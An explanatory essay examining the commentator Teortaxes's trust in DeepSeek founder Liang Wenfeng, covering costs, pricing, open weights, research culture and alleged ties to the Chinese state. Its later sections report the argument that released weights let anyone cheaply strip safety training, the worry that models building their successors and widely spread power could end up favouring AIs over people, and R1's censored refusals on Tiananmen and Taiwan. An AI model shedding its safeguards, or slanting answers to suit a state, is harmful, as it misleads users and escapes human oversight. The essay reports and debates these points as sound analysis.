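# Teortaxes on Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek: motives, culture and the Chinese state

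## Teortaxes, DeepSeek and the record of Liang Wenfeng's statements

Teortaxes is a pseudonymous account on X (@teortaxesTex) that writes about artificial intelligence, and mainly about DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money in a quantitative hedge fund and has given only two long interviews. In them he says the work is motivated by curiosity and promises to keep publishing it. Teortaxes largely believes him, and regards DeepSeek as a research outfit with sincere aims, not an arm of the Chinese state.

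Others trust DeepSeek less. In late January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot app reached first place in Apple's US store, and Nvidia's shares fell by more than a tenth. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla called DeepSeek "a ccp psyop", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US export controls bar from sale to China. In *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected both remarks and pointed out that neither man had offered evidence. He believed neither claim, but he still thought Teortaxes was too trusting.

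### A fan with complaints

Teortaxes openly supports DeepSeek. Their profile describes the account as DeepSeek's "stan #1" (a stan is a devoted fan) and says the race to AGI is "not USA vs China but humans and AGIs vs ape power centralization". On this view, what matters is whether power over advanced AI is spread widely or held by a few, not which country a laboratory belongs to. Someone who believes this has a reason to like a company that gives its models away. They also have a reason to hope that its founder is sincere, which could bias their reports that he is.

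Teortaxes is a fan of DeepSeek but also criticises its models. In late December 2024 DeepSeek's new model, V3, came 22nd on AidanBench, which tests whether a model can keep producing different answers that still make sense. Teortaxes faulted the test for combining several qualities into one score, but conceded most of the criticism. The account said that all DeepSeek's models were "very repetitive", that this was "a huge defect", perhaps caused by the laboratory's own architecture and training method, and that DeepSeek still trailed the best Western laboratories in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. When users reported that V3 sometimes repeated itself without end, the account called these "doom loops" the models' "most atrocious failure mode" and gave them as one reason it made little use of DeepSeek's own website. It also said that low scores for coherence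 as well as novelty would refute its defence of V3.

DeepSeek released R1, its first full reasoning model, the next month. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes in *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), Teortaxes agreed that OpenAI's rival model o1 was "clearly substantially ahead" and complained that R1 mistook its own earlier text for the user's. In one of these posts, Teortaxes suggested that, besides chips, "Wenfeng" might urgently need a thousand more engineers for the next model, "Not geniuses and wizards", to produce varied practice problems that a computer could check. Liang had told an interviewer six months earlier that a shortage of advanced chips was holding DeepSeek back, and Teortaxes accepted this but added a shortage of engineers.

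Teortaxes's forecasts have been less accurate than the account's criticism. In the same weeks, Teortaxes expected "a very smart V3.5 soon", then "a very polished R2", and thought DeepSeek could match OpenAI's o3 within a month if it had the computing power. Teortaxes also wrote that the Party was "blind to this and will remain blind", joking that one could model Beijing's neglect as part of a plot by Washington. In 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1, then V3.1 and V3.2. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory* (2026), a reading list on the company, includes a Reuters headline from June 2025 reporting that R2 had stalled because Liang was unhappy with its progress. The next major version was V4. Teortaxes reads DeepSeek's papers closely, but the missed forecasts suggest that Teortaxes was guessing at the company's plans like everyone else.

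### "Whale Will Never Lie To Us"

The post that drew Mowshowitz's objection was about money. DeepSeek had put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.5 million, using H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Teortaxes passed on a technical estimate of the run's cost and summed it up: "ofc it checks out, Whale Will Never Lie To Us". (DeepSeek's logo is a whale.)

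A rough version of the check takes a few lines. Training needs about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At $2 per chip-hour, $5.5 million buys 2.75 million chip-hours, or about 10¹⁰ seconds. Each chip therefore had to perform about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is around a third of its rated peak at 16-bit precision and normal for a large run. So the price is believable. But the H800 and the H100 do this arithmetic at the same speed, so the calculation has no bearing on Wang's accusation about which chips DeepSeek owned. It also leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

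Mowshowitz called the post "uncharacteristically naive." He said that companies lie, including AI companies. Teortaxes had predicted that people repeating the 50,000-chip figure would get a lasting reputation as frauds, and Mowshowitz said this does not happen to people who spread false stories about AI. He agreed with Teortaxes about the $5.5 million figure, adding that DeepSeek's full costs were orders of magnitude higher. He also shared Teortaxes's view of DeepSeek's goal: "I also believe they intend to build and open source AGI." He was very uncertain, however, which of several possible motives was really driving DeepSeek and whether the present one would last, whatever the people there believed about themselves.

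The whale line reads as a joke added to a calculation, and it is a bit unfair to treat it as a creed. The calculation covers only chip-hours. Nobody can calculate Liang's intentions in the same way, so the account of them has to rely on what he says and how DeepSeek behaves.

Much of the evidence for the account's views consists of posts like these, which are short, often sardonic, and quoted by Mowshowitz or others without the surrounding thread and frequently without a date. The posts quoted above deal with costs, chips, model quality and the Party's inattention, and none discusses Liang's interviews. Readers therefore have to infer the account's trust in Liang from its general stance rather than from a worked-out argument about his statements, and anyone testing that trust has to supply some of the reasoning themselves.

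### Where DeepSeek came from

Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and then went into automated trading. He co-founded the fund High-Flyer in 2015, and it had grown to more than 100 billion yuan by 2021, according to Yu Lili (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*. In 2019 High-Flyer started an AI company and built a supercomputer with 1,100 graphics chips for about 200 million yuan. Two years later it built a second one, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, for 1 billion yuan. It had these chips before the United States restricted sales of the A100 to China in 2022. High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023 and named the new company DeepSeek in May. High-Flyer alone funded DeepSeek until 2026, when DeepSeek first took outside money.

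DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V4 followed in the first half of 2026, beginning with two preview models that Simon Willison (2026) described as almost at the frontier for a fraction of the price.

### Open weights and open source

Liang calls DeepSeek's practice open source, but "open weights" is more exact. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can modify the model and run it on their own machines. Open-source software traditionally comes with everything needed to rebuild it, whereas DeepSeek publishes weights and technical papers. Since R1 it has released its models under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, including free commercial use.

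DeepSeek shares a lot in some parts of its papers. The one on R1 has a section on two methods that the team tried and abandoned, and Mowshowitz wished that more laboratories would do the same. But 1a3orn, another commentator he quotes, noticed that it contains almost nothing about the reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks and automatic checks that supplied the model's rewards during training. Those may well be the most valuable part. Liang's 2024 promise that DeepSeek would not go closed-source covered weights and papers, so he could keep to its literal terms and still withhold the data and exercises that a competitor would most like to have.

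### The two Waves interviews

Both interviews appeared in Waves (暗涌), a sub-brand of the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Yu Lili wrote them and Liu Jing edited them. The first came out on 23 May 2023, when DeepSeek had been named but had no models yet. The second came out on 17 July 2024, two months after V2 set off a price war among Chinese AI companies.

The English versions have caused some confusion. Cosmia Nebula translated both interviews for the forum LessWrong and calls the outlet "DarkWaves". MR Online carries another translation of the second and names the interviewer as "An Yong", which is 暗涌 in Roman letters. The newsletter ChinaTalk published its own annotated translation of the second interview, *Deepseek* (2024), in November 2024, and one ChinaTalk page gives that month as the date of the interview, which took place in July. The date matters because in July Liang was talking mostly to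 Chinese readers about a cheap model that few people outside the field had heard of, while by November DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 and was attracting notice abroad.

In 2023 Liang was hiring, and he told Yu that he was also in touch with possible funders, so his audience included both recruits and investors. Yu plainly admires him and introduces him in the second piece as a technological idealist, but still asks him hard questions. Yu asks whether a trading fund that talks up AI is only after attention for its other business, and how a company can protect itself if it publishes its inventions. The surviving text is edited, so readers cannot tell what Liang hesitated over or what Waves cut.

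The two main translations mostly agree, but they differ on a sentence that bears directly on motive. When Yu asks what is left to defend once DeepSeek gives its innovations away, Liang answers that open source is more a cultural act than a commercial one. He then says 一个公司这么做也会有文化的吸引力, which translates fairly literally as "a company that does this will also have cultural appeal".

| Translation | Wording | Who attracts whom |
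|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | "There is also a cultural attraction for a company to do this." | Openness attracts the company |
| Nebula | "it would create a cultural attraction [to technologists]" | The company attracts people |

Nebula's translation is closer to the Chinese, in which it is the company that has the appeal. Nebula added the bracketed words, but they are a fair guess, because Liang has just been describing the satisfaction that engineers feel when others build on their work. ChinaTalk's version has him talking about a taste for openness rather than something close to a hiring advantage, as in Nebula's, and so makes him seem slightly more disinterested than he was in the interview with Yu.

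The translations also differ on a phrase in Yu's introduction, which praises Liang for putting 是非观 ahead of calculations of gain. ChinaTalk translates the phrase as "right and wrong", which makes Liang sound like a moralist, while Nebula has "true and false", which makes him sound like a scientist. Because the phrase is Yu's, neither translation is evidence of how Liang sees himself.

### The 2026 investor meeting

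The longest record of Liang speaking comes from a meeting with investors on 20 May 2026 that lasted nearly four hours. He did not mean to publish it, but an account leaked in late July. Descriptions of the document vary. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* (2026) calls it a record of a conversation. A personal blog post, *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* (2026), calls it a transcript of 3 hours and 44 minutes that spread on WeChat. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (2026) calls it leaked minutes and attaches "apparently" to several of its figures. The difference matters because minutes would record a note-taker's wording rather than Liang's. Until someone settles which it is, single phrases from the meeting deserve less weight than the same phrases would in Waves.

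The document is probably genuine. Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a funding round and again put off plans for a stock-market listing, which would be an odd response to a forgery. Some of the contents also seem like things no publicist would plant. According to ChinaTalk, Liang remarked that DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips less than its bigger rivals do because it can "acquire some noncompliant chips". This doesn't confirm Wang's claim about 50,000 H100s, because Liang was speaking sixteen months later and gave no number. But it suggests that DeepSeek's public account of its hardware has been incomplete, which is awkward for the claim that the company never lies.

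The meeting was private, so Liang had less reason to perform for the public than he did in the interviews. But what he said there is still imperfect evidence of what he wants, because he was speaking to investors who needed to hear both that the mission was grand and that the business would survive it. After going through the minutes, ChinaTalk reached a view of his sincerity close to that of Teortaxes. It described Liang as someone who "sincerely holds a specific and highly personalized worldview", partly because of how much of his own fortune he had put into the project.

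## Whether curiosity and openness explain what DeepSeek does

If Liang means what he says, DeepSeek should behave differently from a company that depends on selling models. It should put research ahead of products, charge less than it could, keep publishing even when that becomes expensive, and let its researchers choose their own problems. DeepSeek has mostly done these things, and that record is the best argument for Teortaxes's view of the company. But nearly all of it also makes business sense, for reasons Liang himself has given.

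### No commercial reason

When Yu asked Liang in 2023 why DeepSeek would do research instead of building applications, he said the research was "driven by curiosity". He wanted to test the conjecture that human thought may be a process of language, and that a language model could therefore develop into a general intelligence. He said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the work, because basic research earns too little. He compared High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people at home who want to play.

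Liang's answer was a terrible sales pitch. He was talking to possible funders at the time, and he told Yu that venture capitalists wanted a quick exit and had little patience for research. A founder who privately expected large profits would have had every reason to mention them. But the answer would have appealed to the young researchers he was trying to hire, and he risked little by giving it while High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek.

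Fortune (2025) gives a less romantic account, in which High-Flyer lost money after regulators cracked down on quantitative trading and, under further pressure, moved towards AI, which the Chinese government was promoting. (The same article reports colleagues of Liang saying that he doesn't care about wealth or fame.) The dates count against the simplest version of this account, since High-Flyer started its AI company in 2019 and had its A100s before ChatGPT existed. Liang told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few of these chips, but they are weak evidence of curiosity, because a fund that relies on AI for trading has an obvious use for a large computer. A High-Flyer manager, Cai Liyu, told the *Financial Times* that all the fund's strategies used AI by 2021, according to an extract in *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* (2024), an essay by the forum writer DaseindustriesLtd.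 Regulation may have led Liang to look beyond trading, but it doesn't explain why he chose a laboratory that gives its results away.

DeepSeek's neglect of its own products fits his account better. R1 came out without function calling, which lets a model operate other software, and it handled long conversations badly. Teortaxes thought these gaps would be easy to fill and that DeepSeek had left them for lack of resources, mainly computing power. Mowshowitz accepted this in *On DeepSeek's r1*. At the 2026 investor meeting, according to ChinaTalk, Liang said DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products the year before but kept them because the users were so loyal. He also told the investors that hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, was a product problem and not a priority. That answer appears in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's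 fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of selected questions and answers that Liang has not confirmed. Teortaxes attributes the neglect to scarcity rather than principle, but both could be true, since a laboratory short of chips has to neglect something and DeepSeek chose to neglect its customers.

### What the low price covered

V2 started a price war in May 2024 by charging $0.28 for a million tokens of output. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek neither subsidised its prices nor sought large profits, and had set this one "slightly above the cost". Teortaxes later used arithmetic to defend DeepSeek's training bill, and DaseindustriesLtd had already done the same for V2's price. DeepSeek's paper on V2 reported that one server with eight H800 chips could generate more than 50,000 tokens a second. So in an hour:

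50,000 × 3,600 = 180 million tokens

180 × $0.28 ≈ $50

Processing users' text earned the same amount, because the server could read 100,000 tokens a second and DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million. DaseindustriesLtd estimated that such a server rented for $15 an hour or less. On these figures, DeepSeek needed no subsidy from High-Flyer, and the essay was right to reject the idea that the price was a stunt.

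But $50 is more than three times $15, not slightly above it. The best defence of Liang's phrase is that only a fully loaded server produces 50,000 tokens a second. Demand drops at night, and a server that averages 30% of its top speed earns barely enough to cover its rent. Liang may also have been counting salaries and research, which the estimate leaves out.

That defence is harder to make for R1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output, nearly eight times the V2 price, although R1 uses less than twice as many parameters for each token. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that it would take in $562,027 a day if it billed every token at R1's full price. It put the profit at 545% of cost, which implies a computing bill of about $87,000 a day. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower, because the app was free, V3 cost less and night-time users got a discount. ChinaTalk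 mistakenly treats the $562,027 as money that DeepSeek earned.

Liang gave investors a similar ratio in 2026. According to the blog kuber.studio, he said that a server pays for itself in ten months and stays in use for sixty.

| Period | Income | Computing cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, 2024 | $50 an hour for a fully loaded server | $15 | 3.4 |
| V3 and R1, February 2025 | $562,027 a day, theoretical | about $87,000 | 6.5 |
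| Liang's figures, 2026 | 60 months of a server's earnings | 10 months of earnings | 6 |

These ratios leave out research, training and most salaries, so they are a poor guide to DeepSeek's overall profit, but they do show that selling access to its models can be a good business. Liang now agrees. He told the investors that he expected a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, and that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could survive as a listed company by selling access alone. He also said that Bell Labs had no need to commercialise its research, "whereas we explicitly do". In 2024 Yu had praised DeepSeek as the one Chinese start-up that gave up trying to "want it all" (ChinaTalk's translation), but in 2026 Liang answered "we want it all" when asked how he would balance research against the capital markets.

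Liang could have been sincere in 2023 and changed his mind once the money appeared. DeepSeek's pricing is also some evidence of restraint. When R1 came out, OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of o1's output, and the American hosting company Fireworks charged $8 for R1. DeepSeek could have tripled its price and still undercut both. It may have wanted users more than profit margin, as young companies often do, but Liang had told Yu that grabbing users was not the main aim, and DeepSeek's treatment of its app supports this.

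### Giving the models away

ChinaTalk believed Liang's remark that open source is more cultural than commercial, and argued in early 2025 that readers should take his statements of principle at face value. At the time, Chinese executives commonly thought open models were bad business. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, called open source "a kind of IQ tax". ChinaTalk quoted the writer Kevin Xu, who said engineers work on open source anyway because they are thrilled when a foreign company uses their code, and will fix bugs day and night for the recognition.

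Liang said in the same 2024 interview that a manager can put that feeling to use. In his view, a closed model protects a company only until rivals catch up, so DeepSeek has to protect its team instead. Engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He repeated the point to investors in 2026, saying that open source and low prices give employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the organisation together. ChainCatcher reports that he also offered to help other companies, even rival model makers, provided they didn't poach his people. Giving away the weights while guarding the staff is consistent with him believing that DeepSeek's value lies in its team.

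Yu pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI and Mistral had both started open and later become closed, and asked whether DeepSeek would follow. "We won't go closed-source", Liang said. In an essay that summer, DaseindustriesLtd made much the same case for DeepSeek as Teortaxes does, but ended "agnostic about the motivations". DaseindustriesLtd noted that DeepSeek had not shared an updated version of V2's chat model or some promised work on theorem proving, and feared that the company might become closed as Mistral had. Within seven months DeepSeek had released V3 and R1. It has kept to the MIT licence since then, and the *'DeepSeek' directory* lists a steady run of papers and releases up to the V4 preview in 2026.

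Liang kept this promise after it became expensive. R1 made DeepSeek famous, and many Chinese companies and government bodies connected it to their internal systems. Those that run the weights on their own machines pay DeepSeek nothing. A founder interested only in profit might well have kept the next model's weights private.

Still, the commercial and cultural explanations have predicted the same behaviour so far, because DeepSeek has been chasing the leaders. A company that is behind gains attention and recruits by publishing, and has few secrets that its stronger rivals lack. DeepSeek has not yet built a model clearly better than anyone else's. If it did, secrecy would become much more valuable, and the two explanations would predict different behaviour.

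### Outside investors

In 2024 Yu also asked Liang about fundraising and press reports that High-Flyer might spin DeepSeek off and list it. Liang replied that he had no financing plans "in the short term" and that money had never been the problem. He ruled out financing only for the near future, though people sometimes remember his answer as a vow to stay independent. DeepSeek raised nothing from outsiders for nearly two years afterwards.

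DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in 2026, raised 50 billion yuan, and The Low Down reports that Liang put in 40% himself. Backlist's *DeepSeek reportedly raised $7.4B at a $50B valuation* (2026) cites The Information's report that investors had to invest through a partnership run by Liang. ChainCatcher says the minimum stake was at first 3 billion yuan, which very few Chinese funds could afford, and then 1.5 billion. These are the terms of someone who wants money without supervision. They address Liang's 2023 complaint about impatient venture capitalists, and they make DeepSeek's direction depend even more on what he happens to want.

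After the leak in July 2026, DeepSeek told prospective investors in a second round that it was pausing the deal, as Fan and Li (2026) reported for Bloomberg. Liang has reportedly postponed a stock-market listing more than once, but he has not ruled one out.

Liang's explanation of why DeepSeek needs more money is muddled. He told the investors that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality labelled data as American laboratories buy, but two questions later he said the bottleneck was time and had little to do with capital. He no longer talks as if chips were the only constraint.

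### How the researchers work

Liang describes DeepSeek as a place where researchers follow their interests. He told Yu that the team behind V2 consisted of recent graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years out of university, and that none had come back from abroad. He said he hired for passion and curiosity, and that anyone with an idea could use the training chips without asking permission.

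His best example is multi-head latent attention, which V2 introduced. As a language model writes, it uses stored data about every earlier token, and in a long text this data fills the chip's memory and limits how many users the chip can serve. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version instead. According to Yu, it cut the memory needed to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount, which did a lot to make V2 cheap. Liang said that a young researcher had surveyed the existing kinds of attention and suddenly thought of an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team around the idea and spent months making it work. So researchers were free to come up with ideas, but management decided which idea got a team. Liang himself said that projects start from the bottom, but DeepSeek assigns resources from the top once one looks promising.

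By 2026 Liang was describing a slightly more structured way of working. ChinaTalk reports that managers try to keep assigned tasks to half of working time, and that researchers spend the rest on their own projects if there is computing power to spare. "We generally don't work overtime," Liang said in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026). (Fortune describes the meeting as a session with staff, but the questions plainly come from investors.) This is unusual in an industry known for "996", working from nine to nine six days a week. Liang presented it as a way to be productive, because research needs a relaxed environment and DeepSeek does very few things.

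At the same meeting he said, "You could say half our company is now labelling data". This included half of the core researchers. It fits less well with the picture of free inquiry, because labelling means writing and checking the examples from which a model learns, and few people do that out of curiosity. The two statements don't contradict each other, since labelling could make up the assigned half of the week. Teortaxes deserves some credit for identifying, in January 2025, the kind of work that would later occupy DeepSeek's best people. In a post that month, Teortaxes asked for a thousand ordinary engineers to produce varied, checkable problems.

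Most accounts of this culture come from Liang or from people who work with him. Yu did notice that the meeting rooms in the middle of the office had doors on both sides, which staff said allowed chance encounters. DeepSeek researchers and others in the industry told her that Liang was more like a geek than a boss and read papers and wrote code every day. These details are believable, but they come from a friendly article that includes no disgruntled former employees.

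The journalist Tim Culpan thinks the hedge fund explains more than Liang's ideals do. In Culpium's *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley*, he argues that quantitative funds make money by finding inefficiencies and that DeepSeek applied the same habit to computing. He rejects the popular theory that American chip controls forced DeepSeek to be efficient, because Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance faced the same controls and did not respond the same way.

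Liang's account supports part of this. In 2023 he told Yu that High-Flyer already hired people without experience and set no performance targets, so DeepSeek inherited much of its culture. But Culpan's argument against the chip theory also applies to his own theory, because High-Flyer was one of four leading Chinese quantitative funds and the other three had not produced a DeepSeek. Hedge funds are also secretive, so a background in one is a strange explanation for publishing everything. On openness, Culpan says that many hands make light work and that staff like belonging to a global community, which is close to what Liang says.

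### The distillation allegation

Culpan also wrote that DeepSeek had "borrowed" from other companies' models by using their output. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through fake accounts. According to the title of Anthropic's report, as given in the *'DeepSeek' directory*, the three laboratories together had more than 16 million conversations with Claude from more than 24,000 accounts. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of those conversations, or roughly 1%, to DeepSeek.

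That is too little to explain how DeepSeek builds its models, and copying Claude's answers could not have produced multi-head latent attention. The fake accounts do more damage to trust in the company's word. Liang told Yu that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and if Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was quietly doing some of both. DeepSeek does allow others to train on its own models' answers. It used R1's output to train six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and released those too. So it may think that anyone should be free to learn from a model's answers, though Anthropic had not agreed to that.

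### Whether sincerity makes it safer

Mowshowitz's main objection to DeepSeek would stand even if Liang's motives were good. In *On DeepSeek's r1* he argues that a company can never take back weights once it has published them, and that anyone who has them can cheaply remove the safety training. They can also cheaply improve the model. He accepts an estimate that turning V3 into R1 cost $2 million to $3 million in computing, so a company that releases a strong base model has in effect released the reasoning model that others can make from it. The only protection he sees is that models are not yet capable enough to do the worst things. When people reply that no company would be foolish enough to release a true AGI, he points out that doing so is DeepSeek's stated mission. On this argument, Liang's sincerity increases the danger, because someone who didn't believe in openness would probably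 stop publishing at some point.

Liang doesn't seem to have an answer, or to feel the need for one. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. This is striking because he told the investors that each DeepSeek model should help to build the next one, and that progress might speed up as a result. That process is what worries many safety researchers most. DeepSeek has done some safety work. An early paper, quoted by DaseindustriesLtd, mentions an alignment team working on models that are "helpful, honest, and safe", and R1's training included a stage for harmlessness. But neither addresses the problem of users removing that training.

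Teortaxes came closest to a reply in January 2025, after suggesting that DeepSeek should train one copy of a model to set problems for another. Zack Davis, a writer on AI risk, asked what would keep this safe without humans involved. Teortaxes answered that both copies should have incentives to be "very nice" and that it would then be "mostly smooth sailing", but added that it "might be harder than I put it". Mowshowitz laughed at this, though he thought training the two copies this way was worth trying.

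Their deeper disagreement is about power. Teortaxes mainly fears power held by a few, so he sees wide distribution as protection. Mowshowitz thinks spreading power helps people only while they are the most capable agents around, and that it helps the AIs after that. His worry is much weaker if the AIs are reliably nice. But Teortaxes's suggestion to Davis concerns how a laboratory trains its own model, and anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it.

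## Whether DeepSeek acts for the Chinese state

Teortaxes's clearest denial that DeepSeek works for Beijing comes from posts around the release of R1 in January 2025. The account wrote that the Party was "blind to this and will remain blind". That answers charges like Neal Khosla's "psyop" remark, because the Party couldn't be running a laboratory it hadn't noticed.

The forecast in that post failed almost immediately. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang. The post's claim about the past has held up better, but it is narrower than it seems. Arguments about whether DeepSeek is an arm of the state usually combine four questions: whether the state funds DeepSeek, directs it, limits what it can do, or gains from its work. Beijing censors companies that it doesn't fund, and it gains from research that no official ordered. Much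 of the evidence against DeepSeek is good evidence that the state limits the company or gains from its work, but accusers present it as proof of control.

### Funding

DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer for money until 2026. Liang told Yu in 2023 that the fund had an adequate research budget and could, if necessary, redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official who studies AI at the think tank CSIS, testified to Congress that DeepSeek's computers and staff came from High-Flyer.

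The claim that DeepSeek received state money rests largely on a tax category. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025), authorities in Zhejiang province listed High-Flyer as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023. The status brings lower taxes and access to research subsidies, and Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, inferred that DeepSeek had official support "at the highest level". That is a big leap, since hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies hold the same status. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the *Washington Post* that DeepSeek was not the "chosen one" among the country's AI start-ups and that many others had received more government money and contracts. Mowshowitz quoted this to support his view that R1 surprised Beijing.

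The crackdown on High-Flyer's business also counts against the charge. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, dates it to 2021, and regulators tightened the rules again in 2024. If the state was using High-Flyer to pay for DeepSeek, it was also restricting the business that supplied the money. Even if the pressure helped push Liang towards AI, it applied to the whole industry and didn't fund DeepSeek.

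At the 2026 investor meeting, Liang said that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, because the Party has so much power over a small laboratory, and suggests he was assuring investors that he would be careful with money. The remark was about a future rescue, so it isn't evidence about past subsidies. The prediction may also be wrong, since a government might well rescue a company it has held up as a national success.

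Backlist, relaying The Information's report on DeepSeek's 2026 funding round, doesn't name the outside investors, so a state-backed fund may have been among them. Investors reportedly had to go through Liang's own partnership, so any such fund would have a financial stake but probably little formal say.

### Direction

People who accuse DeepSeek of acting for the state often start with Liang's meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest* translates the state-television report, which describes a symposium where experts and entrepreneurs commented on a draft of the annual Government Work Report. The guests came from education, science, culture, health and sport as well as business. Kevin Xu, the investor and former GitHub employee, told ChinaTalk that, according to the most reliable leak, Liang told the premier that DeepSeek needed more chips. If so, Liang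 was lobbying the state, not taking orders from it. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* reports that MiniMax's founder attended the equivalent symposium a year later. The invitation was therefore an honour but not a sign of a special arrangement with DeepSeek.

In February 2025 Liang also joined Xi Jinping's meeting with the heads of private companies (The Standard, *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*). In *DeepSeek and Tencent Bundle*, the blogger afraw wrote that Liang's seat beside Tencent's chairman was close to a state certificate, but described the state's role as "strategic coordination and implicit endorsement" rather than control. That month DeepSeek did not attend a technology symposium held by Zhejiang's Party secretary, though Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree did. Trivium China (2025), a research firm,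 thought DeepSeek had probably turned the invitation down. If that guess is right, Liang felt free to refuse the most powerful official in his own province.

Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* found that in 2023 DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of thirty "main drafting units" for a national plan on data-security standards. So part of the bureaucracy knew about DeepSeek well before R1, and "blind" was too strong. But governments routinely ask technology companies to help write technical standards, so being one of thirty drafters is better evidence that officials knew DeepSeek than that they controlled it.

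In a March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" (quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto*, 2025). It argued that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and added that the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to make its models cause harm. The Internet Governance Project called the accusation an "increasingly tiresome trope" after similar campaigns against Huawei and TikTok, and pointed out that OpenAI was asking its government to ban a competitor.

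OpenAI's legal point is sound, and it's a good reason not to type secrets into DeepSeek's app. But the same law covers every company in China, so it doesn't show that the state controls DeepSeek. The law also matters much less for the downloadable models, because someone who runs the weights on their own machine sends DeepSeek nothing. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, noted that OpenAI hadn't made clear whether it meant DeepSeek's own service or its open weights.

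In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile and shapes its answers to suit the Party. China Mobile is state-owned, and the US government lists it as a Chinese military company. The link to China Mobile strengthens the privacy case against the app, though Mowshowitz had already warned in January that DeepSeek stores user data in China. Neither finding is evidence that officials choose what DeepSeek researches or when it releases a model.

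The most serious charge came two months later, in June 2025, when a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers, and that it had provided technology services to military research institutes. Reuters could not verify the records. The official also accused DeepSeek of getting large numbers of Nvidia H100s and of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

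The 150 mentions are weaker evidence than they sound. Anyone, including the Chinese army, can download DeepSeek's models, so a procurement notice for a system that runs R1 doesn't show that the company helped. The claim about services is different because it would mean that DeepSeek's staff did work for the military. If it's true, Teortaxes's picture of a research outfit with no interest in state power needs correcting. The official published no contract or name that would let outsiders check the claim.

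Other accusations concern the companies around DeepSeek. Washington Examiner's *China's AI 'myth'* describes a report from the American Security Project, a think tank, which found that DeepSeek gets cloud computing from Inspur and servers from Sugon, two firms that the US government has linked to the Chinese military. Wuhan's state-assets agency owns one of DeepSeek's infrastructure providers. These are supplier relationships, and in China the big sellers of computing equipment tend to have state customers or state owners. A laboratory that avoided them all would have trouble buying servers.

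The best evidence that officials pushed DeepSeek concerns its choice of chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that after R1 the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training, while keeping Huawei's chips for running the model. If this is accurate, Beijing influenced a central technical decision and may have delayed DeepSeek by months. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia also suggests that officials hadn't ordered it to use Huawei's chips.

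### Censorship and passports

DeepSeek's models follow the Party's line on subjects the Party cares about. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes the chatbot refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or even answer "who is Xi Jinping?" The chatbot also said that Taiwan is part of China when asked, and cited Chinese state media. In January 2025, the testing company Promptfoo tested R1 with 1,360 prompts on topics sensitive in China, and the model gave a canned refusal to about 85% of them. Promptfoo chose the prompts to provoke refusals, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

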